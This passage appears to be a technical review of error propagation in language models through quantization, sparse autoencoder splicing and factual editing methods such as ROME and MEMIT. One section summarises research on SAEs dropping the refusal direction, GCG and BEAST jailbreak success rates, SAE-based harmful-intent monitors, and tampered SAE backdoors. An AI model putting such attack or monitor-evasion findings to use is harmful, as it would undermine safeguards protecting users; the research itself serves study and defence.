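Very small errors may not get absorbed. When Jing and colleagues reduced the noise to 0.01 percent of the activation's length, it grew with depth wherever they added it. They suggest that only larger errors engage the nonlinear parts of the network that pull activations back toward their usual values. But they ran their models in 16-bit arithmetic, which can round a number by nearly 0.05 percent, several times the size of this noise, so some of the growth could come from rounding differences. Jing and colleagues argue that the gradual change between the two noise levels rules out a numerical artifact, but rounding could also produce a gradual change, because it would matter less as the added noise got larger.

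Absorption is also weaker in small models. Zhou and colleagues describe the accumulated error with

R(l+1) ≈ G(l)·R(l) + Q(l),

where R(l) is the squared relative error entering block l, Q(l) is the error that the block adds, and G(l) is the factor by which it multiplies the error it receives. Suppose every block adds 0.001. After 30 blocks, the total is 0.03 if G is always 1, about 0.16 if G is 1.1, and less than 0.01 if G is 0.9.

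In Qwen3 models rounded to 3 bits with GPTQ, most of the error at every depth came from earlier layers. The middle layers of the smaller models kept amplifying this error, while the larger models mostly preserved it or reduced it slightly. The larger models also added less error in each block. This fits their better performance. The 14-billion-parameter model kept 88 percent of its above-chance score, compared with 31 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. But size helped little at 2 bits, where even the largest model kept only 8 percent.

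A model that absorbs errors well on average can still fail at particular tokens. Chen and colleagues excluded from their main analysis the 0.28 percent of positions where the quantized activation's length differed from the original's by more than half at some depth. Across several models and kinds of text, new errors offset 50 percent of the added relative error, but 30 percent when these positions were included. Some of these failures badly changed the model's predictions, and others had little effect.

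Errors can also spread through generated text, because each token a model produces becomes input for the next ones. Chen and colleagues avoided this by always giving both models the same text. On math problems, the quantized model's top choice still differed from the original's at 8.3 percent of positions. If these differences were independent, a 100-token answer would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing none, though a different token wouldn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

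More severe changes can ruin generation while leaving multiple-choice scores fairly good. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight MLP layers from Mistral 7B. Its average on multiple-choice tests fell from 69.3 to 64.3 percent, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require written solutions, fell from 48.4 percent to zero. In a Qwen model, they found that pruning a layer usually left its output pointing in nearly the same direction, and they argue that the softmax causes the harm by amplifying the remaining difference. But they changed only one layer at a time when measuring that similarity, so the result can't show how far the activations drift when several layers are missing.

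### Do the results contradict the linearity theorem?

The linearity theorem allows errors to grow or shrink as they pass through the network. Malinovskii and colleagues measured the coefficient on each layer's squared weight error using the whole network, so the coefficient includes any growth or absorption in later layers. Other things being equal, a layer whose errors grow gets a larger coefficient than one whose errors shrink.

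Different coefficients can explain the *EvoPress* result. Suppose two layers have coefficients of 10 and 1. A squared error of 0.01 in the first raises perplexity by 0.1, while an error of 0.05 in the second raises it by only 0.05, so the model with the larger total error has the lower perplexity. Different coefficients can also explain why damage varied so much among matrices with almost the same weight error in Dewage and colleagues' study. Those measurements are evidence against ranking matrices by weight error alone, but not against the theorem.

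A better test would vary the error in one matrix and check whether the damage changes in proportion to the square of the error. Dewage and colleagues rounded each matrix to both 3 and 4 bits. The steps in their 3-bit grid are 7/3 as wide as those in the 4-bit grid, which should make the squared error about 5.4 times as large. If the theorem holds at both precisions, the rise in perplexity for each matrix should also be about 5.4 times as large.

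Cancellation can be consistent with the theorem's formula, even though the formula has no terms for interactions between layers. If every block removes half of any error it receives, and rounding adds new errors in random directions, a block's output error will tend to oppose the inherited error. The squared contributions from different layers will still add up on average, each reduced by a fixed factor. Chen and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the direct effect of rounding accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the cancellation.

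Absorption that depends on the size of the error would be harder to reconcile with the theorem, because no single coefficient can describe a layer that shrinks larger errors but amplifies smaller ones. The theorem covers only small errors, and its predictions for Llama 3.1 8B failed below about 3 bits. Above that, they were accurate even though the rounding error roughly doubles with each bit removed. This suggests that the coefficients stay fairly constant over the range that matters most in practice, although at 7 or 8 bits the rise in perplexity is too small to test them well.

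The coefficients may still vary with the kind of text. Chen and colleagues found that, in the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, relative error built up faster on math problems than on web text. A coefficient based on ordinary text could therefore underestimate the damage to mathematical reasoning.

All this concerns errors in the weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that a layer's output error is proportional to its weight error, with a constant that depends on the layer, only when the layer's inputs are equally strong in every direction. For activation error, the closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' formula, which has a separate factor for each layer and no interaction term. With measured values of G and Q, the formula closely reproduced the accumulated error in the Qwen3 models. But those values came from the same quantized models, so the match doesn't show that the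 formula can predict accumulated error before quantization.

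## Does the part a sparse autoencoder misses matter?

The error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the part of the activation that the researcher hasn't explained, whereas quantization error is something engineers accept to get a smaller model. If the SAE's error is mostly noise, its features describe nearly everything the network uses at that layer. But any explanation built from those features leaves out something important if later layers rely on the error.

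### Training an SAE and splicing it back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero, which gives one number per feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. In the standard version that Braun and colleagues use for comparison, training minimizes

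‖x − x̂‖² + φ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and φ sets the penalty for using features. Their SAE has 46,080 features for an activation of only 768 numbers, so without the penalty it could simply copy the activation. Another common design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token. In either case, the average number of active features per token is the SAE's L0.

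To test whether x̂ is good enough for the rest of the network, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, splice in x̂ in place of x at every token, and run the remaining layers. The certification framework in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) also works with this spliced model. The test is severe in the residual stream because the stream holds everything the earlier layers have passed on, so later layers have no other source for whatever x̂ leaves out.

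### How "loss recovered" flatters

The usual score for a spliced model is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

L_original is the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when the activation is set to zero. *Aligned Training* (2026), which presents a method for improving SAEs, still uses this definition.

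Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the activation zeroed. The score is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91 percent, even though the SAE has raised perplexity from 7.4 to 20.1. The score is high because setting the whole residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

The same thing happens with real SAEs. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page for a widely used SAE from Google DeepMind, lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the activation zeroed. A model guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have almost the same loss as the zeroed one. The SAE scores 0.99, but using it raises the model's perplexity by 12 percent and produces a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original predictions. In Tseng and colleagues' tests of another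 model, rounding every layer to 3 bits with GPTQ produced a divergence of 0.069. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but replacing the activation at one layer of Gemma seems to do about as much damage as fairly aggressive quantization of a whole network.

Researchers still find high scores reassuring. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that explain 77.6 percent of the variance in the activations and recover 98.3 percent of the loss, and takes this as confirmation that they preserve the model's predictive behavior. If zeroing the activations raises Llama's loss about as much as it raises Gemma's, the missing 1.7 percent adds about 0.16 to the loss, which increases perplexity by 18 percent.

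The raw increase in loss is easier to interpret, although its significance also depends on the starting loss. Going from a loss of 3 to 2 takes far more training than going from 13 to 12. One way to account for this is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model to the same loss as the spliced one. For a 16-million-feature SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4, this was about a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

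Neither version of the loss measures how far the spliced model's predictions have moved from the original's. In *ScopeSAE*, for example, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from nine layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, choosing for each token the layer that most affected the prediction. With the reconstruction spliced in, the loss was 0.20 lower than the original model's, so loss recovered was 103 percent. A standard TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.10. But the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was about 4.5 times as large with the new SAE as with the standard one. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to reduce the divergence, it fell by 80 percent and the loss rose to 0.07 above the original's.

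Zeng and colleagues then split the SAE's error into two parts, one along the gradient of the next token's log-probability and one perpendicular to it. Adding back the first part lowered the loss by 0.11, while adding back the second raised it by 0.33. They conclude that the SAE sharpens predictions by filtering out the second part. That may be useful for some purposes, but the original model carries the discarded part forward and its predictions are affected by it, so the part matters to someone who wants to know how that model works.

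### Are the errors worse than random ones?

To test whether an SAE's errors are unusually harmful for their size, one can replace x with either x̂ or a random point the same distance from x, and compare how much each changes the predictions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recount in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that Gurnee ran this test earlier that year on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Puzzlingly, the SAE's reconstruction caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random point did, depending on the layer.

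Correcting for length didn't close the gap, although SAEs with a penalty on feature strength tend to produce reconstructions that are slightly too short. The gap also remained when only one token's activation changed, so it can't be explained by SAE errors at many tokens reinforcing one another in a way that random errors wouldn't. It was much smaller for SAEs trained on attention layers, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Replacing one layer's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

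Lee and Heimersheim doubted that the random points were a fair comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while a random error spreads evenly over all 768, so much of it may fall in directions the network doesn't use. They built more realistic errors by taking the difference between two other activations and scaling it to the required length, using both real activations and artificial ones with the same averages and correlations. An earlier attempt had used the difference between another activation and the one under test, which did more damage because it partly erased the original activation.

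With the new comparison, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAEs of varying sparsity changed the predictions about as much as the realistic errors did. At other layers, the two effects could still differ considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the predictions depend equally on 50 of the 768 directions, and real activations vary only within 200 directions that include those 50. On average, a random error puts 50/768, or 6.5 percent, of its squared length into the 50 directions that matter. An error spread evenly over the 200 puts 25 percent there, so by the second-order formula for KL divergence, it does nearly four times as much damage as a random error of the same length. The two errors differ only in that the second is confined to the directions in which real activations vary.

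So SAE errors in GPT-2 probably aren't harmful in some special way. But changing the comparison doesn't change how much damage they do. Anyone who estimates a tolerable reconstruction error by adding random noise to a model will still set the limit too high for an SAE. The result also doesn't show that the SAE has found all the important features, because an SAE that missed a random selection of real features would make errors that resemble differences between real activations.

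### What the error consists of

The error is partly predictable rather than unstructured noise, so studying it may be useful. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear regression from the activation x to the error x − x̂ for hundreds of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used 150,000 activations to fit the regression and 97,000 others to test it. It explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, and about half in a typical case. When they predicted only the squared length of the error, they could explain 70 to 95 percent of the variation. Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

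If the SAE leaves out a direction entirely, the error is the activation's component in that direction, so a linear regression on the activation predicts it perfectly. The regression does worse if the SAE uses the wrong features for some activations and the right ones for others. A large predictable part therefore suggests that the SAE mostly fails to represent whole groups of directions. Leaving these out can change the model's behavior. In the two-number refusal example from the start, dropping h₁ leaves a perfectly predictable error, but h₁ determined whether the model refused.

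The unpredictable part seems harder to remove. In the middle layers Engels and colleagues examined, it stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as SAEs got larger at a fixed L0. When they trained a separate SAE on each part of the error, the one trained on the unpredictable part had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features. They suggest that this part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn than the predictable part does.

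They also checked whether the model uses either part of the error by splicing in activations that contained different components of it. Both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. This is the most direct evidence on whether what the autoencoder misses matters, and it rules out treating either part as noise that later layers ignore. The test measured average loss on ordinary text, so it doesn't show which abilities depend on which part.

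It is still unknown how much of the error can be removed. As SAEs get larger, their reconstruction error fits a curve that levels off above zero, which has led researchers to speculate that there is a part of the activation that no SAE can capture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the leveling-off is a property of the fitted curve and doesn't prove that every method would hit the same limit. The survey also notes that people use "dark matter" for several quantities, including the error itself and the share of a computation that passes through it.

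### Training on the network's output

If later layers care about some errors more than others, one remedy is to train the SAE on what those layers produce. Braun and colleagues compared three training objectives, each with the same kind of sparsity penalty. The local objective is the squared error above. The end-to-end objective replaces it with the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the spliced model's, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The third objective adds a term for the layers in between:

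KL + β / (L − l) · Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖² + sparsity penalty.

Here l is the layer with the SAE, L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the layers after l. The vectors a⁽ᵏ⁾ and â⁽ᵏ⁾ are the activations at layer k in the original and spliced models, and β weights the whole term. The term discourages the SAE from getting the right answer through a different computation.

At equal L0, both end-to-end SAEs raised the loss of GPT-2 small less than 45 percent as much as the local SAE did. The table compares three SAEs with similar increases in loss.

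| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end one to preserve predictions equally well. Giving it a larger dictionary or twice the training text barely helped. With the plain end-to-end SAE, later activations strayed far from the originals. Adding the third term brought the match in the late layers back to about the local SAE's level and kept most of the gain in sparsity, which makes this version the most attractive of the three for interpretability. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

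Lee and Heimersheim tested how strongly single features influence the output by pushing activations along the direction of one inactive feature. At similar L0, features from the plain end-to-end SAE changed the predictions less than local ones did, although one might expect end-to-end training to give features more influence. Features from the version also trained to match later layers had less effect than local ones for small pushes, but the difference narrowed for larger ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the plain end-to-end features are spread too evenly over all directions, including ones that real activations rarely use. A set of features can jointly give a good reconstruction without each being an important part of the model's computation. Braun and colleagues also found that plain end-to-end training produced different features from different random seeds, which suggests that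 the features may not belong to the model itself.

### A short fine-tune

The cost of end-to-end training may be mostly avoidable. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error almost to the end and switched objectives for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 percent of a typical training run. The new objective is

½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL ),

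with α reset at every step so that both terms have the same size. Without this adjustment, one term could swamp the other, since their sizes differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

The fine-tune closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in loss between the spliced and original models. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, in about half the time. It did worse with 20 active features per token, where training hadn't converged. With 160, ordinary training on squared error was already about as good as end-to-end training, so the choice of objective matters most when few features are active.

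Karvonen also tried small trainable corrections to the language model and extra linear maps after the SAE's encoder. Each lowered the loss on its own, but combining them with the fine-tune added little, so they were probably all fixing the same problem. Even a correction to the SAE limited to two directions per weight matrix gave more than half the fine-tune's benefit. A good part of the damage from a locally trained SAE apparently comes from something simple and widely shared that can be fixed without discovering thousands of missing concepts, so a lower loss after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the SAE now explains much more.

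The interpretability test results fit that reading. On SAEBench, a standard collection of such tests, the fine-tune helped one older type of SAE at sparse probing, which checks whether individual features indicate particular concepts. The same SAEs got worse at a test of whether removing a few features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. TopK SAEs changed less. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly concludes from separate experiments that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, since newer designs had improved it without consistently doing better on the tasks of interest.

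Another approach keeps the squared error but, before training, removes directions that matter little. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated how strongly each direction at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They kept only the 1,536 most influential of the 2,304 directions. This improved the performance of simple classifiers that used the activations directly on SAEBench's concept-recognition tasks. Their SAEs, however, improved only slightly with very few features and not at all with more. Averaging over prompts could also discard directions that matter only for rare prompts, such as harmful requests.

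### Replacing several layers at once

Studying how features at different layers work together may require several SAEs in the model at the same time. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, point out that SAEs trained separately waste capacity, because most of what is in the residual stream at one layer was already there a few layers earlier. They fit a linear map that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one's, and train the later SAE only on the map's prediction error. The reconstruction is the map's prediction plus the SAE's output.

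They replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia 1.4B, an open language model, with SAE reconstructions. The new SAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance in the activations, depending on sparsity, and ordinary ones explained 82 to 90 percent. Although their reconstructions were less accurate, the new SAEs again preserved the loss better, at every level of sparsity, when every SAE received the original model's activations as input. With 320 active features per layer, the loss with the new SAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unchanged model.

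The comparison isn't quite even, because the new method can use up to four times as many features. In that test, only the last replacement should affect the loss, since it overwrites the whole residual stream with a reconstruction of the clean activation. An ordinary SAE makes this reconstruction from its own active features, while the new method also uses the active features passed on from the SAEs at the three earlier layers.

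In the more realistic test, each SAE receives activations that the earlier replacements have already altered. The new method did better with 160 or 320 active features per layer, but ordinary SAEs did better at the sparsest settings. Poduval and colleagues also found that replacing all four layers with ordinary SAEs did much less damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone, especially with few active features. That makes sense if the SAEs tend to drop the same information, since a later SAE can't lose what an earlier one has already removed. Because of this gap, testing SAEs one at a time is a poor way to predict how a model will behave with several in place.

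### Refusals and jailbreaks

Everything so far concerns average predictions, but for safety it matters whether the missing part includes something like the refusal direction. Researchers tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat with two SAEs that differed only in their training text. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes a lot of web text, and the other on a million conversations between people and chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

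On chat text, the usual scores were close. The web-trained SAE recovered 95.1 percent of the loss and the chat-trained one 96.2 percent. But the web-trained SAE reconstructed the refusal direction much less accurately. It needed more than 32 features to represent the direction better than a single feature of the chat-trained SAE did. Removing that single feature's direction from the model's activations made the model answer harmful requests at least as readily as removing the refusal direction itself did. Removing the direction of the closest feature in the web-trained SAE was less effective.

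Harmful requests addressed to an assistant hardly ever occur in web text, so an SAE with limited capacity gains little from learning a feature for them. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat text with activations from the base model, before its chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with activations from the chat model. Perplexity on chat text rose 65 percent with the web-trained SAE and 48 percent with the chat-trained one, which gave some warning of a problem but didn't point to refusals. The researchers didn't count refusals with either SAE spliced in. A spliced model that loses most of its refusal direction would probably refuse less often, but this experiment doesn't show by how much. It also covers only one very small model.

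SAE developers have since paid more attention to chat models. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, found that it helps to process each conversation separately, because the usual practice of joining unrelated texts into long blocks lets attention layers carry information from one text into the next. With their method, splicing in an SAE changed the loss by about half a percent or less. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. Each SAE trained on a base model has a second version fine-tuned for the chat model. The company wants people to use the collection to study behaviors including jailbreaks and refusals.

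Good coverage of chat text may not be enough for monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful intent, then tested them on prompts unlike the training prompts. Classifiers that used SAE features did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that use the whole activation. Either the SAEs had dropped some of the relevant information or they had scattered it over too many features to be useful. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result.

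Splicing an SAE into a model can also make the model harder to attack. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted pretrained SAEs at one middle layer of six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They then attacked the models with GCG and BEAST, two programs that search for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The median success rate fell from 55.0 to 19.05 percent for GCG and from 19.35 to 9.7 percent for BEAST.

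These results suggest that the part of the activation the SAE misses affects the model's behavior. Saiyed and colleagues took strings that worked against unmodified models and tried them on versions of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs of different sparsity. The attacks succeeded 21.2 percent of the time with an average of 310 active features and 0.9 percent of the time with 11. They worked less often as the SAE passed on less, as one would expect if they depend on fine details of the activation that an SAE trained on normal text doesn't reproduce.

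A sparser SAE also does more general damage to the model, and a damaged model may fail to write a usable harmful answer just as it fails at other things. Saiyed and colleagues found that choosing a layer meant trading off resistance to attacks against ordinary performance. It is also slightly unclear how strong the attacks were. According to the main text, the headline figures come from attacks optimized against the model with the SAE in place, but according to a figure caption, the attacks were carried over from the original model, which would be a much easier test to pass. Strings optimized against the versions with SAEs also worked on unmodified models, with success rates of 18 to 44 percent, so a search through the SAE can still find effective attacks.

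An SAE could therefore weaken refusals by leaving out the direction that produces them, or strengthen a model's resistance to an attack by leaving out what the attack relies on. Loss recovered would be about the same in both cases. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the standard quality scores can stay largely intact even when someone has deliberately tampered with the SAE and the model's behavior changes.

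## Does an edit to one layer stay contained?

Editing a model is meant to change one thing, such as its answer to where the Space Needle is, and preserve the rest of its behavior, whereas quantization and pruning are meant to preserve all of it. The edit rewrites weights in only one layer or a few, but it changes the input to every later layer.

### Storing a new fact in one matrix

Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts by running it on factual prompts and adding noise to the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer. They then restored parts of the original activations. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring attention outputs at that token raised it by only 1.6 points. ROME therefore edits an MLP in the middle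 of the network.

The table of keys and values that ROME rewrites is this MLP's second weight matrix, W. A subject's key is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject's name, and the output there is its value. To make a chosen key k\* return a new value v\* with the least total squared change to the old keys' values, ROME sets

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here C holds the second moments of the old keys, like M in GPTQ. GPTQ's compensation uses the same calculation, except that ROME fixes the matrix's output for one key and GPTQ fixes the value of one weight. ROME's edit is a rank-one change, so it can shift the output only along v\* − Wk\*. The size of the shift depends on how much the input overlaps with C⁻¹k\*.

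Suppose W and C are both the two-by-two identity matrix, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 2). The old value was (1, 0), so the required shift is (−1, 2), and the denominator is 1. The edited matrix is

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [2, 0]] = [[0, 0], [2, 1]].

The edited layer returns (0, 2) for the edited key, and it still returns (0, 1) for (0, 1), a key at right angles to the edited one. But for an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), it now returns (0, 2) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The two subjects now have the same value, so if (0, 2) makes the model answer "Paris", it will answer "Paris" for both. This happens even though the edit gave its own key exactly the intended value and the formula minimized the squared error it was given.

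ROME computes k\* by averaging the subject's key over about 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, because the key varies with the words before it. ROME uses the same texts when it searches for a v\* that produces the new answer. The search also includes a KL divergence term that keeps the model's predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. This term compares the model's outputs before and after the edit, but only for the edited subject.

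### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME must store each new value exactly. MEMIT drops that requirement and, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, minimizes the squared error on new facts together with the error on old ones. If K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the differences between their desired and current values, the change to the matrix is

R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

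where C₀ is the average second-moment matrix of the old keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. If C₀ were the identity matrix in the example above, MEMIT would go only halfway, and the key (1, 0) would return (0.5, 1).

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) also spread each edit over several layers, because smaller weight changes tend to be safer. Their method, MEMIT, edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It first finds what the residual stream should contain after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

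After MEMIT stored 10,000 facts at once, GPT-J answered 96.7 percent of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After 10,000 successive ROME edits instead, its accuracy was 21.0 percent on the edited questions and 0.9 percent on the unrelated ones.

The sharing rule assumes that a vector that works in layer 8 will also work, scaled down, in layer 3, even though layers 4 to 8 process whatever layer 3 adds. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting each layer's share directly into its output. In all three models tested, the earliest layer's share raised the probability of the new answer by less than 0.1, while a vector computed specifically for that layer raised it by nearly 1. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because an early layer's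 share is meant to be only a fraction of the full change.

Li and colleagues' repair, BLUE, gives better evidence. It edits only the first and last layers of MEMIT's range and computes a separate vector for each. In a test of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100, MEMIT alone made the new answer more likely than the old one in 65.7 percent of cases, and BLUE raised this to 99.6 percent. The score for leaving other facts unchanged also rose, from 51.6 to 83.8 percent. BLUE keeps the same least-squares objective but changes how the edit is divided among layers, so much of MEMIT's collateral damage in this test came from how it divided the edit.

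Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error in each layer's weight change. This limit grows with the layer's distance from the last edited layer. They argue that it also grows with the number of successive edits, but the keys from earlier edits enter their formula through a matrix inverse, which would normally make the limit smaller. They did measure larger errors after more edits, so another part of the formula may be growing.

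### One edit that ruins a model

A single edit can do much more damage than confusing two subjects. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert statements from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements, into three models. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model and counted it as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000.

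| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Original perplexity | Highest perplexity after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 (0.35%) | 68 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 85 (0.39%) | 50 | 184,391 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 (0.10%) | 37 | 7,751 |

The worst edited models produced nonsense. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 61 percent to zero on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Even an edit as ordinary as adding the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter made GPT-J's text incoherent.

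The usual test for side effects, which checks whether answers to a few unrelated questions have changed, could miss a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL, about who makes a piece of Apple software, got a perfect score on that test while perplexity rose to 6,275. Another, about the location of Vanderbilt University, got the lowest possible score although it left perplexity unchanged. Averages over thousands of edits also hide collapses, since fewer than 1 in 250 edits caused one.

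ROME's objective turned out not to be the main cause. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published code didn't implement the published formula. It used the averaged key k\* in some places and the key from the bare prompt, k°, in others:

(v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k°).

If the same key is used throughout, the denominator is k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is always positive, but with two different keys it can be close to zero. Suppose the averaged key in the worked example is still (1, 0) but the bare key is (0.01, 1). The denominator is then 0.01, and the edited matrix becomes [[0, 0], [100, 1]]. This matrix maps the bare key to (0, 2), so the edit appears to have worked, but it maps the unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 60.8).

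Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault and measured it. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 12.78 for others. They also explained why so few facts triggered it. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the subjects whose edits caused collapse were a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token in these models can't use information from any other token, and its activations differ greatly from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject moves it out of the first position, so the averaged key no longer resembles the key computed without that text.

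Llama 2 avoids this problem by automatically adding a special token at the start of the text. Removing that token made the model collapse on such subjects too. The 21 collapses that occurred with the token in place involved subjects ending in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

Using the averaged key everywhere kept the highest perplexity for the formerly dangerous edits within about 3 points of the original in all three models. But most of those edits then failed, with only 5 percent succeeding in GPT-2 XL and 31 percent in GPT-J, because test prompts still began with the subject and therefore produced the unusual key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before these prompts, success rose to 100 percent in both models, although paraphrases worked in only 17 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 33 percent in GPT-J. The code had caused the collapse, but the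 failed edits reflect a limit of the objective, which guarantees the new value for only one of the keys a subject can produce.

### Damage from successive edits

The repair also helps when someone makes many edits to the same model. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the new fact was more likely than the old one in 97.9 percent of cases with Gupta and colleagues' corrected version of ROME, compared with 62.4 percent with the original code. The correction eliminated sudden collapse, but the edits still gradually damaged the model. The corrected version scored 59.5 percent for leaving neighboring facts unchanged, compared with 80.6 percent when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had found a similar steady decline with MEMIT.

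*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this by changing a matrix only in directions that the protected keys don't use, known as their null space. In the worked example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the key to protect. The smallest edit that leaves its value alone gives

Ŵ = [[0, 0.75], [2, −0.5]].

This returns (0, 2) for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) for the protected key, as required. But (0, 1), which the original edit left unchanged, now returns (0.75, −0.5). If (0, 1) were also protected, the protected keys would span both dimensions and no edit would be possible.

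The same problem occurs in real layers. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that a large sample of keys usually uses every direction at least slightly, so any change to the weights affects the output for some of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in the second-moment matrix is below a threshold such as 0.02. As a result, each edit disturbs old values slightly, and the disturbances accumulate. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the total disturbance was often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, which doesn't guarantee that old values stay unchanged.

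AlphaEdit dropped the penalty for changing old values, and BetaEdit restores it. BetaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recalculates the allowed directions about every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues tested it with one edit at a time, a harder setting than the batches of 100 common in earlier work. The table shows how often the new answer was the top prediction of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The last column gives the model's accuracy after BetaEdit on facts that should not have changed, compared with about 22 percent before editing.

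| Successive edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit | Other facts, BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% | 15.1% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% | 10.2% |

BetaEdit keeps working much longer, but after 10,000 edits the model has lost about half its accuracy on the other facts. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test falls only from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000. AlphaEdit did much better on GPT-J, where 82.6 percent of edits still worked after 10,000, so the number of edits a model can take depends heavily on the model.

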